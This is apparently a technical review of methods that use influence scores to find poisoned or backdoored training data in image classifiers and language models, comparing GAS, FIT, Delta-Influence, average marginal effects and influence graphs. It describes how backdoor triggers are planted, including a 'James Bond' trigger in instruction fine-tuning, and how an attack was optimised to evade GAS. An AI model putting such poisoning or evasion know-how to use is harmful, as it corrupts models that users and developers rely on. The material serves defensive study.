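Retraining the last layer for CIFAR-10 took about 7 seconds. Each query then took 0.10 seconds, compared with an average of 267 seconds with influence functions. Numerical problems also caused influence functions to give every training example a score of exactly zero for more than 30% of test images.

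The method is fast because it ignores the lower layers. Representer values can still show that a triggered input has features similar to those of the poisoned examples. But if the poisoned examples created that similarity by training the lower layers to detect the trigger, the values don't measure that effect.

### What each method stores and computes

| Method | Stored from training | Work done once | Work for each query |
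|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function with LiSSA | Final parameters | None | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products, then a gradient for every training example |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final parameters | Fit and factor two matrices per layer, then measure the curvatures | A few matrix products, then a gradient for every training example, which many queries can share |
| TRAK | Several models | Train the models, compress every training gradient to $k$ numbers and invert a $k \times k$ matrix for each model | One compressed gradient per model, then dot products |
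| TracInCP | Checkpoints and learning rates | None, or save compressed training gradients | A gradient for every training example at every checkpoint, unless saved |
| Representer points | Final parameters | Retrain the last layer and save each example's features and $\alpha_i$ | A dot product for each training example |

Computing a gradient for every training example takes about as much arithmetic as one pass through the data during training. TracInCP repeats this at each checkpoint, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out. Saving the training gradients greatly reduces the computation for later queries, but full gradients take up far too much space. For a model with a billion parameters, each training example would need a billion numbers. TRAK's compression reduces this to $k$ numbers per example for each model.

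## Why plain influence scores miss poisoned examples, and how rescaling helps

Influence scores for a triggered input often fail to rank the poisoned examples highest, for two main reasons. A trained model usually fits poisoned examples very well, which makes their gradients tiny. Poisoned examples also tend to be alike, so deleting any one of them changes little.

### A well-fitted example has almost no gradient

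Every estimator in the previous section depends on the training example's gradient or on part of it. The chain rule splits that gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the vector of class scores that the network computes before converting them to probabilities, and $\ell$ is the loss as a function of those scores. The factor $\partial\ell/\partial a$ is the error signal. With the usual cross-entropy loss, its entry for the example's own label is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. This entry has size 0.001 at $p = 0.999$ and 0.4 at $p = 0.6$. If two training examples with these probabilities are otherwise equally relevant to a query, the worse-fitted one, at $p = 0.6$, scores 400 times as high.

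Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. It appears as the factor $1 - p_i$ in TRAK's formula and as part of $\alpha_i$ in the representer-point method. They prove that for a model with a single output and a standard loss, such as the logistic or squared loss, a lower loss always means a smaller error signal. With several classes, this is usually but not always true.

The penalty is large for poisoned examples because a trigger is such an easy feature to learn. Hammoudeh and Lowd demonstrated this with a test that should have been easy. They added 150 MNIST zeros labeled "airplane" to a clean training set of the 10,000 frog and airplane images in CIFAR-10. Networks trained with the zeros classified every test zero as an airplane, while those trained without them sorted handwritten digits into the two classes almost at random, so the 150 zeros were clearly responsible.

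The researchers trained 30 networks this way and used a random test zero as the query for each. None of the four standard estimators (influence functions, representer points and two versions of TracIn) consistently ranked the training zeros among the five most influential examples. Influence functions ranked frogs highest, although frogs were not in the predicted class. The zeros typically had losses several orders of magnitude lower than the photographs.

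The two versions of TracIn outperformed the methods that use only the final model by up to a factor of ten. They use checkpoints from throughout training, including some at which the zeros still had a high loss. TracInCP, which scores every example at every checkpoint, also beat the version that credits an example only for the batches it appeared in. The zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude during the third pass through the data, so in the batch-only version a zero's score depended heavily on when in that pass it was used.

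### Deleting one poison leaves the others

The other problem is redundancy, since deleting one of many near-copies may change nothing. Karthikeyan and Søgaard point out that this can happen even in convex models, so estimating the effect of single deletions more accurately would not solve it.

In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found the group effect in a backdoored image classifier. They poisoned 20 of about 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using a red square as the trigger. Influence functions ranked only 2 of the 20 in the top 190. The researchers then trained 39 models, each without one image, to measure the actual effects of the 20 poisoned images and of the images at both ends of the ranking. Many poisoned images had effects almost as small as those of clean images.

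When the training set contained 50 poisoned images, deleting a random half of the set did not change the model's score for the attacker's label. The score fell from one to zero somewhere between keeping 50% of the data and keeping 10%, which left about 25 and 5 poisoned images respectively.

### Training on random subsets

Lin and colleagues therefore measure what an example adds to training sets of many sizes. Let $U(S)$ be the score that a model trained on the subset $S$ gives to the attacker's label on the query. The average marginal effect (AME) of an example $z$ is

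$$\text{AME}(z) = \mathbb{E}_S\left[\,U(S \cup \{z\}) - U(S)\,\right]$$

They draw $S$ by picking an inclusion probability $p$ at random from 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, then including each of the other examples with that probability.

Suppose a backdoor needs any two of three poisoned examples. Deleting one from the full training set leaves the backdoor intact because two remain, so all three have a leave-one-out effect of zero. But adding one to a random subset creates the backdoor whenever the subset contains exactly one of the other two. At $p = 0.5$ that happens half the time, so the average effect is 0.5.

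Training separate pairs of models for each of 50,000 images would be impractical, so Lin and colleagues estimate all the effects together by regression. The data has one row per trained model and one column per training example. Each entry is $\frac{1}{\sqrt{v}\,p}$ if the model's subset included the example and $-\frac{1}{\sqrt{v}\,(1-p)}$ if it didn't, where $v$ is the average of $\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$ over the possible values of $p$. With this scaling, each example's coefficient in the best linear fit to the models' scores equals $\text{AME}/\sqrt{v}$.

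There are far fewer models than training examples, so ordinary regression has no unique solution. The method instead uses LASSO, which penalizes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and so sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few examples matter to the query, which is a reasonable assumption when a small number of poisoned examples caused the output. To set a threshold for the coefficients, the method also adds dummy columns, called knockoffs, for examples not used in training. Any coefficient a knockoff receives is noise, so the knockoffs show how large a coefficient can arise by chance.

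The method had a true positive rate of 58.8% and a precision of 95.3% on the 20 poisoned images that influence functions had mostly missed. In a test on a million Amazon book reviews, grouped into 1,000 sources of which 11 were poisoned, it found 97.3% of the poisoned sources at 99.0% precision. When Lin and colleagues planted three different triggers, with 20 poisoned images each, the method identified the images behind the trigger in the query with a precision of at least 96%.

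The drawback is the amount of training. The CIFAR-10 test with 20 poisoned images took about 2,500 models. Training one model from scratch took 108.5 seconds, so training them all would take about three days on the same hardware, although the defender could reuse the models for any number of queries. Briefly fine-tuning the original model instead took only 7.9 seconds per subset. But with the same number of models, the true positive rate fell to 0.8%, and raising it to 64.8% took six times as many models. Lin and colleagues also set the number of models using the true number of poisoned examples, which a defender would not know.

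### Comparing gradient directions

Groups of similar poisoned examples make the low-loss penalty worse, because each one helps the model fit the others. Hammoudeh and Lowd remove the penalty by dividing every gradient by its length, leaving only its direction. They call this renormalization. Applied to TracInCP, it gives gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

$$\text{GAS}(z,z_q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(z_q,\theta_i)}{\|\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\|\,\|\nabla L(z_q,\theta_i)\|}$$

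As before, $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ are the saved checkpoints and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate. The formula above omits a constant factor for the batch size. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. The query uses the label the final model predicted, whether or not it is correct.

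Suppose a query has the gradient $(1, 0)$. A well-fitted poisoned example has the gradient $(0.001, 0)$, and a badly fitted clean example has the gradient $(0.04, 0.398)$, with a length of 0.4. The plain dot product with the query is 0.001 for the poisoned example and 0.04 for the clean one, so the clean example scores 40 times as high. Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the gradients' lengths, is 1 for the poisoned example and 0.1 for the clean one.

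Dividing by the length of the query's gradient changes how much each checkpoint contributes to the sum, though it wouldn't affect the ranking if there were only one checkpoint. The query's gradient tends to be largest early in training, when the parameters are still close to random, and at checkpoints where the model's prediction differs from its final one. Without the division, those checkpoints would dominate the sum, even though the features behind the final prediction did not yet determine the model's output.

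A similar imbalance exists between layers. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's backdoored networks, the first and last layers held only 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the query's gradient. A poisoned example that matched the query mainly in the middle layers could go unnoticed. Layerwise GAS (GAS-L) therefore divides each layer's part of the gradient by its own length:

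$$\text{GAS-L}(z,z_q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\sum_{\ell}\cos\left(\nabla_\ell L(z,\theta_i),\,\nabla_\ell L(z_q,\theta_i)\right)$$

where $\nabla_\ell$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $\ell$.

In the MNIST zeros test, every rescaled estimator consistently ranked zeros in all of its top five places. Rescaling raised the area under the precision-recall curve by as much as 25 times, and GAS did best by a wide margin. GAS takes essentially the same computation as TracInCP because the division is the only extra step.

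GAS discards the size of each example's gradient, so it no longer estimates how much an example changed the query's loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that an example with a large gradient does move the model further. Ignoring this is usually worthwhile for finding poison, because the defender wants to know which examples pushed the model in the same direction as the query. But GAS scores are not suitable for predicting how much the loss would change if the defender deleted those examples.

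### FIT: looking for a heavy upper tail

GAS still needs a query, which Hammoudeh and Lowd's framework for identifying targets (FIT) looks for among the test inputs that the defender is worried about. FIT relies on the fact that an attacker with few poisoned examples needs each of them to have a strong effect. Most training examples have weak influence on an ordinary test input and very few have strong influence, but an attacked input has an unusual cluster of training examples with very high scores.

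FIT works as follows:

1. Compute the GAS or GAS-L score of every training example for every test input on the list.
2. For each test input, convert the scores $v_1,\dots,v_n$ into anomaly scores $\sigma_j = (v_j - \text{median}(v))/Q$, where $Q$ is a measure of spread.
3. Take the $\kappa$-th largest anomaly score as the weight of that input's upper tail.
4. Rank the test inputs by this number. The one with the heaviest tail is the likeliest target.
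5. Delete the training examples whose anomaly scores for that target exceed a cutoff, retrain and check the target again. If the model still gives the attacker's label, recompute the scores and repeat.

FIT uses the median and $Q$ instead of the mean and standard deviation, which a few extreme scores can distort. To compute $Q$, FIT sorts the absolute differences between all pairs of scores from smallest to largest, takes the value about a quarter of the way through the list and multiplies it by 2.2219. The multiplier makes $Q$ match the standard deviation when scores are normally distributed. In a task with many classes, FIT works better when it calculates the median and $Q$ only from training examples with the target's predicted label, and compares the target only with other test inputs that received that label.

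Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and $\kappa = 10$. If the anomaly scores for an ordinary input follow a normal distribution, the tenth largest will be about 3.5. If 50 poisoned examples have scores of around 10 on an attacked input, the tenth largest will also be around 10, and the input will stand out. With only five poisoned examples, the tenth largest score would belong to a clean example and the attack would be much harder to detect.

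Computing GAS for every test input takes a lot of compute when the model is large. Hammoudeh and Lowd first ranked their language model's test inputs using very few checkpoints, then computed the full scores only for the inputs with the heaviest tails.

### Results on speech, images and text

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their methods on four published attacks:

- A backdoor in a recogniser of spoken digits, in which a short burst of white noise at the start of a recording made the network hear the next digit up.
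- Backdoors in two-class CIFAR-10 classifiers, triggered by one or four altered pixels or by faint noise across the whole image.
- A poisoning attack on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, which the researchers trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The attacker wanted it to misclassify one chosen phrase.
- A clean-label attack on a single CIFAR-10 test image.

Given the attacked input, GAS and GAS-L ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly for the speech and text attacks, and found most of them in the two image attacks. FIT, which searches for the attacked inputs themselves, was nearly perfect for both backdoors and the text attack. For the clean-label attack, it ranked the target first about three times out of four.

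The next table shows what happened when the researchers deleted high-scoring examples with GAS and retrained.

| Attack | Poisoned share of training data | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed | Attack success rate before | Change in clean accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 1% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% | 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 1.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% | −0.1 |
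| Text poisoning | 0.07% | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 0.2% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% | 0.0 |

The most impressive result is on text, where only 50 of more than 67,000 training examples were poisoned. GAS led to the removal of nearly all of them along with about 13 clean ones, a precision of close to 80%. In the image backdoor, 131 poisoned images were removed along with about 49 clean ones (0.50% of the clean data), a precision of about 73%. An earlier defence designed specifically for the clean-label attack had removed an average of 4.3% of the clean data.

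After cleaning, the attack success rate on the chosen target was 0% in every case. This is weak evidence that the cleaning worked, because the procedure continues until the target's prediction changes. Performance on triggered inputs not used in the cleaning is better evidence. Across all targets, the attack success rate on these inputs fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor.

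These removal tests also started from randomly chosen inputs that the researchers knew were targets. A defender who relied on FIT to find the target would sometimes start with the wrong input, especially in the clean-label attack. An attacker could also plant examples to cause needless deletions. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest capping how much data the procedure may remove before a person has to investigate.

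They list three situations in which FIT may fail:

- There are too few poisoned examples compared with $\kappa$.
- Poisoned examples make up a large share of the data, such as 10%, so they no longer look like outliers.
- The poisoned examples have no more influence on the target than clean examples do.

An attacker who knows about the defence would aim for the last of these. When Hammoudeh and Lowd optimized the clean-label attack against GAS, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The drop is small, but one attack on small images does not rule out a more effective evasion.

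Rescaling also improved the area under the curve for methods that use only the final model, typically by a factor of ten and in one case by a factor of more than 600. The original area in that case must have been below 0.002, so the unscaled method was close to useless there.

### Searching without a bad output

A defender with no list of suspicious inputs can compare the training examples with one another. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*. They reason that poisoned examples all train the model to link the same trigger to the same label, so removing one should affect the predictions on the others more than removing one clean example affects the prediction on another.

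In an influence graph, each training example is a node. The edge between two examples has a weight $w_{ij}$, the average of the influence of $i$ on $j$ and of $j$ on $i$, estimated with influence functions. The defender then looks for the group $V$ of $m$ examples with the highest average edge weight:

$$\hat V = \arg\max_{|V| = m}\; \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j;\; i,j\in V} w_{ij}$$

The group size $m$ has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise the best group would always be the two examples joined by the strongest edge. No known algorithm finds the best group in reasonable time, so Sun and colleagues use two approximate searches. Greedy search starts with the strongest pair and adds one example at a time. Agglomerative search starts with every example on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the highest average weight.

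Text triggers are often single words, so for text this method estimates the influence of one training example on each word of another example and keeps the largest value.

On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, every method in the comparison worked well against a simple pixel backdoor, cutting the attack success rate after cleaning and retraining from 93.4% to between 2% and 5.4%. The methods differed much more when the trigger varied from one image to the next. Agglomerative search reduced the attack success rate to 57.2%, while the best alternative, a 2021 predecessor of GAS, left it at 84.3%. For backdoors triggered by mixing two images, the figures were 34.7% and 75.5%. On film reviews with 10% of the data poisoned and a particular sentence structure as the trigger, they were 14.6% and 77.3%.

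The high poisoning rates probably put the forerunner of GAS at a disadvantage, since Hammoudeh and Lowd's approach depends on poisoned examples being outliers. The influence graph's strong performance is harder to explain, because Sun and colleagues did not rescale the training gradients, so the low-loss penalty should have affected their scores too.

They also assumed that the defender knows how many examples are poisoned. In the image experiments they removed 1.5 times that number, so at least a third of the removed images were clean. Computation is another serious limit, because a training set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs and the time for either search grows with the cube of the number of examples.

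Many older detectors look for clusters in the network's internal representations, but some newer attacks make the representations of poisoned and clean examples overlap. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each training example by its influence on the model's parameters. In the influence-function derivation, this is the vector $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, before it is multiplied by the query's gradient. Computing this vector requires no query, so the defender can look for clusters or outliers among the vectors without comparing predictions.

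Liu and colleagues tested this "influence space" against eight backdoor attacks. Its silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own group than to the nearest other group, was on average 122% higher than that of internal representations. Averaged over three datasets, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time after a defence in influence space, compared with 47.2% after one based on representations. This is strong evidence that poisoned examples can have a distinctive effect on the parameters even when their representations look normal.

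### How far to trust the estimates

Critics have also questioned whether influence functions are accurate enough for deep networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi tested them on datasets ranging from a table of flower measurements to ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate for small convolutional networks, often wrong for a very deep and wide one, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the network's depth and width, the penalty on large weights during training, the approximation of the inverse Hessian and the choice of test input.

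Three years later, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still described the cause of this fragility as unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. The damping constant may be part of the cause, since small changes to it changed the scores a lot in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's tests. Averaging over 20 models did not help. On MNIST, the correlation between two such averages was 0.005 for influence functions, compared with 0.94 for TracInCP.

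Bae and colleagues replied to the critics in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They argue that influence functions in deep networks answer a different question from retraining. The damped formula approximates the solution to the problem of slightly adjusting the finished model, which Grosse and colleagues later used to judge EK-FAC. Bae and colleagues call that solution the proximal Bregman response function. The name comes from the Bregman divergence, which is the term $D_i$ in that problem. If $y$ is the model's output on a training example and $y^s$ is its output at the end of training, the divergence is

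$$D(y, y^s) = \ell(y) - \ell(y^s) - \nabla\ell(y^s)^\top(y - y^s)$$

This is the gap between the loss and its straight-line approximation at $y^s$. With the squared loss $\ell(y) = 0.5(y-t)^2$, where $t$ is the correct answer, it equals $0.5(y-y^s)^2$.

For the usual convex losses, the divergence is never negative and is zero when the outputs have not changed. The penalty for moving the parameters is also zero at the start, so the trained parameters exactly minimize the adjustment problem before any reweighting, even if training stopped early. This restores the assumption used to derive influence functions.

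Bae and colleagues show that the damped estimate equals the solution of a linearized version of this different problem. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes it as the exact influence for the problem itself, but *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) notes that for the full nonlinear problem it is accurate only for small changes in weight. The latter paper extends the problem to whole groups of examples and compares its estimates with the nonlinear solution rather than with retraining.

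The reply explains why an influence estimate can disagree with retraining without being a bad estimate. But this is of limited use to someone tracing poison, who wants to know what the model would have done without the poisoned data. The group effect also remains, because the adjustment problem penalizes changes to the model's output on every training example, including the other poisoned ones. Giving one poisoned example less weight should therefore still change little.

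Karthikeyan and Søgaard propose judging influence methods by whether they find known poison, instead of using leave-one-out effects, which are unstable, as the standard. They added a trigger to 100 training images of one class, changed the labels to the other class and averaged the scores over 20 models. On MNIST zeros and ones, every method scored the poisoned training images as more influential than the clean ones for triggered test images. On handwritten letters, only Grad-Cos and the two versions of TracIn did so. Grad-Dot failed on the letters, and Grad-Cos differs from it only by dividing both gradients by their lengths.

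## Comparing influence scores before and after the query is altered

GAS improves influence scores by rescaling the gradients of the training examples. Another approach keeps the ordinary scores and changes the query. If a trigger caused the query image to be misclassified, damaging the trigger or changing the image's label should break the image's link with the poisoned examples and lower their scores. Clean examples have no special link with the trigger, so their scores should change less.

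In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a detector for image classifiers, and they call the drop "influence collapse". This detector produced the CIFAR-100 and Witches' Brew results described earlier.

### From one bad output to a list of suspects

The defender starts with one affected test image $x$ and the wrong label $y$ that the model gave it. The method then works as follows:

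1. Compute every training example's influence score on the query $(x, y)$, using EK-FAC.
2. Give the image a random label $y'$, and blur, rotate or recolour it.
3. Compute every training example's score again and subtract the original score.
4. Repeat with other alterations, and flag the examples whose scores fall past a threshold under nearly all of them.

Let $s(z, z_q)$ be the influence score of training example $z$, with the sign chosen so that a positive score means support for the label in the query. If $T_j$ is the $j$-th way of altering the image, the change in the score is

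$$\Delta_j(z) = s\big(z, (T_j(x), y')\big) - s\big(z, (x, y)\big)$$

The method flags $z$ if $\Delta_j(z) < \tau$ for at least $m$ of the $k$ alterations, where the threshold $\tau$ is negative and $m$ is close to $k$. (The preprint prints its influence formula with a minus sign that would turn these falls into rises, but the falls it reports fit the convention used here.)

Requiring agreement between alterations filters out falls in the score that happen by chance. Suppose a clean image's score has an even chance of falling past the threshold under each of ten alterations. If the alterations were independent, only about 1.1% of such images would have scores that fall past it under nine or more. But all ten versions come from the same picture, so the falls are correlated and the actual share is higher.

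Scoring altered queries takes little extra computation because the training gradients are the same for every version of the query. Ten alterations add only ten query gradients and the matrix products that go with them.

### Why a poisoned example's score should fall

The last layer of the network offers a simple case. Let $f$ be an example's features and $e$ its error signal, which is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the labelled class. The gradient of the last layer's weights is $e f^\top$. Ignoring curvature, the score of training example $i$ is therefore

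$$s_i = (e_i \cdot e_q)\,(f_i \cdot f_q)$$

The first factor compares the errors of the training example and the query, and the second compares their features.

For example, a trigger on a picture of a cat might make the model assign a probability of 0.99 to truck and 0.01 to cat. If this picture is the query and its label is "truck", its error signal is $-0.01$ for truck, 0.01 for cat and 0 for frog. Suppose a poisoned training image, also labeled "truck", has an error signal of $-0.02$ for truck and 0.02 for cat. If the two images' features have a dot product of 1, the poisoned image's score is 0.0004.

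Changing the query's label to "frog" makes its error signal 0.99 for truck, 0.01 for cat and $-1$ for frog. The poisoned image's score falls by 0.02 to $-0.0196$ because training on that image pushed the model towards "truck", which is now a wrong answer. A clean truck image with the same error signal but no trigger might have a feature dot product of 0.1 with the query, so its score would fall by 0.002, a tenth as much.

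Altering the image changes the second factor. Blurring or recolouring can damage the trigger, so the query's features no longer match those of the poisoned images. If no similarity remained, the poisoned images' scores would be zero. A clean cat image should lose less of its similarity to the query, because a blurred or rotated cat still looks like a cat.

This part of the explanation holds only if the alterations damage the trigger. An attacker who expects blurring, rotation and recolouring could choose a trigger that survives all three, and the method would then have to rely on the changed label.

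Subtraction does not remove the low-loss penalty either. Influence scores are linear in the query's gradient, so the change in a score can also be written as

$$\Delta_j(z) = \big(\nabla L(T_j(x), y') - \nabla L(x, y)\big)^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

This is an ordinary influence score with the difference between two query gradients in place of a single query gradient, so it still scales with the size of the training example's own gradient. In the cat example, the score of a badly fitted clean truck image would fall by 0.04, twice as much as the poisoned image's score, if its errors were 20 times as large and its similarity a tenth as large.

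### Results on image classifiers

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested three attacks on each dataset, including a patch backdoor and Witches' Brew. The detailed figures come from the preprint *Delta-Influence* (2024).

On the CIFAR-10 patch backdoor, altering the query improved EK-FAC's true positive rate and precision. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

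| Method | True positive rate | Precision | Clean images flagged for every 100 poisoned images in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC alone | 67.1% | 2.8% | About 2,330 |
| Delta-Influence | 99.1% | 17.6% | About 460 |

Delta-Influence missed less than 1% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged about a fifth as many clean images as the other method. Both methods use the same influence estimates, so the improvement comes from comparing scores across versions of the query.

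After removing the flagged images and retraining, Li and colleagues measured the attack success rate in each of the six combinations of attack and dataset. Delta-Influence brought it below 5% in all six, while the nearest rivals did so in three. The rivals included activation clustering and a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in images. The published paper's abstract likewise reports that Delta-Influence removed the attack best in every setting, compared with five detectors and five unlearning strategies across three datasets.

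Unlearning means removing the effect of particular training examples from a finished model, and the most thorough way to do it is to retrain without them. Li and colleagues report that traditional unlearning algorithms often work poorly, particularly when the defender can identify only a few affected examples. Finding more of the poisoned data makes unlearning easier, but the defender may still need to fully retrain the model.

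The method can work from a single affected test input, but when the researchers compared one, five and ten, it worked better with several. This is probably because images that share a trigger usually differ in everything else, so a clean training image that happens to resemble one of them is unlikely to resemble them all.

The query must be an affected test input. When the researchers used a poisoned training image instead, the method failed. So a defender who has found one poisoned example by inspecting the data cannot simply use it as the query to find the rest.

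### The clean images that get flagged

Precision was much lower on CIFAR-100. In the test described earlier, Delta-Influence flagged about 4,300 images, of which 125 were poisoned. Removing every flagged image would have discarded about 8% of the clean training data.

Resemblance to the target class does not easily explain these false positives. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so at least 3,600 of the wrongly flagged images must belong to other classes. Many were probably images the model fits badly, since their large gradients magnify any change in the query. If so, deleting the flagged images would disproportionately remove unusual pictures. The model could then become worse at recognising rare cases with little change in overall accuracy, so a defender should check accuracy on those cases separately.

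Precision was higher in Hammoudeh and Lowd's image backdoor test, where about 73% of the images removed with GAS were poisoned. Their classifiers had only two classes and the attacks were different, so the numbers are not directly comparable. GAS also uses checkpoints saved during training, while Delta-Influence needs only the final model.

A precision of 17.6% may be good enough for cleaning a dataset, but it is far too low for identifying who supplied the poisoned data, since more than four in five flagged images would not be poisoned.

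### Finding the poisoned examples that matter

In the Witches' Brew test, Delta-Influence stopped the attack even though it detected only 19.4% of the poisoned images, because the images it missed could not make the attack work on their own.

This makes sense for an influence method, which ranks training examples by their effect on a particular query, not by whether an attacker altered them. The attacker's changes probably work much better on some images than on others. An image on which they fail still counts as poisoned, so missing it lowers the detector's true positive rate, but leaving it in the training set may do no harm.

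The same true positive rate, 19.4%, would not stop most patch backdoors, because their poisoned examples are nearly interchangeable. In Lin and colleagues' test, about 25 of the 50 poisoned images were enough to keep the backdoor working, and a detector that caught 19.4% of the 50 would leave about 40.

The true positive rate a defender needs therefore depends on the attack, which the defender usually doesn't know. The attack success rate after retraining is a better measure of whether the model is safe to use, but it applies only to the retrained model. Poisoned images that had no effect on one network might affect another with a different architecture, so a company that plans to reuse the dataset still has reason to look for all of them.

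### Reversing the meaning of a sentence

Text has no obvious equivalent of blurring. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Jiawei Li, 2025, revised January 2026) instead changes the sentiment of the test sentences and leaves the trigger in place. The paper covers attacks on instruction fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a language model on examples of instructions and good responses.

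Here, the suspicious training examples are those whose influence scores stay the same when the query changes, whereas Delta-Influence flags those whose scores fall. Suppose the model learns from a clean training example to label a warm film review positive. If a test sentence changes from praise to criticism, that example's influence should change sign. A poisoned example trains the model to answer "positive" whenever the trigger appears, so its influence should stay strong however the rest of the sentence changes.

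To test this, Jiawei Li took 50,000 training examples from ten tasks. In 1,000 of them, the attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" and set the sentiment label to positive. Li then made ten passes through the data to fine-tune a small version of T5, a language model that turns one piece of text into another.

The attack worked on some tasks and had little effect on others. Across 32 test tasks, the share of positive answers rose from 62.1% with a model trained on clean data to 64.4% with the poisoned model. On IMDB film reviews, it rose from 41.6% to 52.2%. Accuracy on a selection of tasks was about 56.5% before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on either clean or poisoned data, and after suspected examples were removed. The model had evidently learned little from the fine-tuning data, so the unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that removing examples did no damage.

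The first version of the detector used a single alteration, adding "Sorry, NOT" before each test sentence and exclamation marks after it. It flagged 653 training examples, which included only 23 of the 1,000 poisoned examples (a precision of 3.5%). Selecting 653 examples at random would have found about 13. The paper's summary table lists a true positive rate of 100% for the single alteration, which does not fit these counts.

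The later version combines six alterations:

- adding "Not:" at the start of the sentence
- replacing words with their opposites
- paraphrasing
- turning the sentence into a question that begins "Is it not true that"
- inserting "never" or "not"
- changing the order of the clauses

Jiawei Li combined the results in two ways. The variance method flags the examples whose influence varies most between alterations. The voting method flags an example only if it looks suspicious under several kinds of alteration.

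On 1,000 film review sentences, 33 of them poisoned (3.3%), the variance method flagged 50 examples, including all 33 poisoned ones (100% recall, 66% precision). The voting method flagged 30 examples, all of them poisoned (91% recall, 100% precision). Removing the 50 examples flagged by the variance method and fine-tuning again brought the share of positive answers back to about the level of the clean model.

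These results are good and the method may well work, but the experiments do not establish why. The original explanation, that a poisoned example's influence stays the same when the sentence changes, implies low variance, yet the method flags examples with high variance. Jiawei Li argues that different alterations interact with the trigger in different ways, while clean examples reverse consistently. But paraphrasing and reordering clauses should preserve a sentence's meaning, so they should not reverse a clean example's influence.

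The improvement in precision from 3.5% is also hard to interpret because the dataset changed along with the method. The older figure comes from the set of 50,000 examples and the newer ones from the set of 1,000.

### Maths problems and a second language model

Jiawei Li also attacked DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter model built mainly for programming. The training data was GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school maths problems. Li altered 1% of them, replacing people's names with "James Bond" and the solutions with "James Bond always wins."

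Maths problems have no sentiment to reverse, so the detector put "What is the opposite of" before each test question and question marks after it. Six of the ten training examples with the strongest unchanged influence were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100.

After Jiawei Li removed the 100 top-ranked examples and retrained, the model never produced the attacker's sentence, and its accuracy on maths problems did not change. The attack had altered about 75 problems, so some 60 poisoned examples must have remained. As with Witches' Brew, removing about a fifth of the poisoned data was enough to stop the attack, but this is more surprising here because all the poisoned examples taught the model the same sentence in response to the same name. The detector may have found the examples that mattered most, or the attack may have been close to failing anyway. Removing 15 randomly chosen poisoned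 examples would help distinguish between these explanations.

The results were much worse on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Jiawei Li could not run the full set of alterations because of memory limits, and instead applied a threshold to the influence scores. With 5% of the data poisoned, this caught every poisoned example at a precision of 5.9%, so it must have flagged about 85% of the training data, which is hardly better than flagging everything.

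### Does the method need no knowledge of the attack?

Jiawei Li says the method needs no prior knowledge of the attack. The first sentiment experiment doesn't support that claim, because it used the 100 test samples with the highest concentration of the attacker's keywords. Choosing those samples requires knowing the trigger, and a defender who knew it could search the training data for "James Bond" directly.

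The maths experiment is a fairer test because it used the first 100 test questions instead of selecting them by keyword. Precision was 60% for the ten most suspicious examples and 15% for the top 100, both below the 66% to 100% reported for film reviews.

Choosing the alterations also takes some knowledge of the attack. Reversing sentiment is a natural choice if the attack changes sentiment labels, but a defender who has seen nothing go wrong would not know to try it. Detecting an attack that makes a model insert faulty code or reveal private information would take a different alteration, and it isn't obvious what the opposite of a programming request would be.

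In another test, Jiawei Li set the detection thresholds using two kinds of alteration and applied them to a third. Average precision was 79%, and the average true positive rate was 96%. This shows the detector does not depend on one way of rewriting a sentence. But the attack and trigger stayed the same, so the test doesn't show that thresholds set for one attack would work on another.

All of these experiments used a single trigger. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence methods detected backdoor data well with one trigger but lost much of their accuracy as the number of triggers grew.

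Delta-Influence also claims to need no prior knowledge of the attack, and its claim is stronger because the defender needs one affected test input but doesn't need to know which part of it is the trigger, and the random label requires no guess about the attacker's aim. Recognising an affected input is still difficult, since an ordinary mistake by the model can look the same as a successful attack. If the defender starts from an ordinary mistake, the method could still flag the clean training examples that contributed to it.

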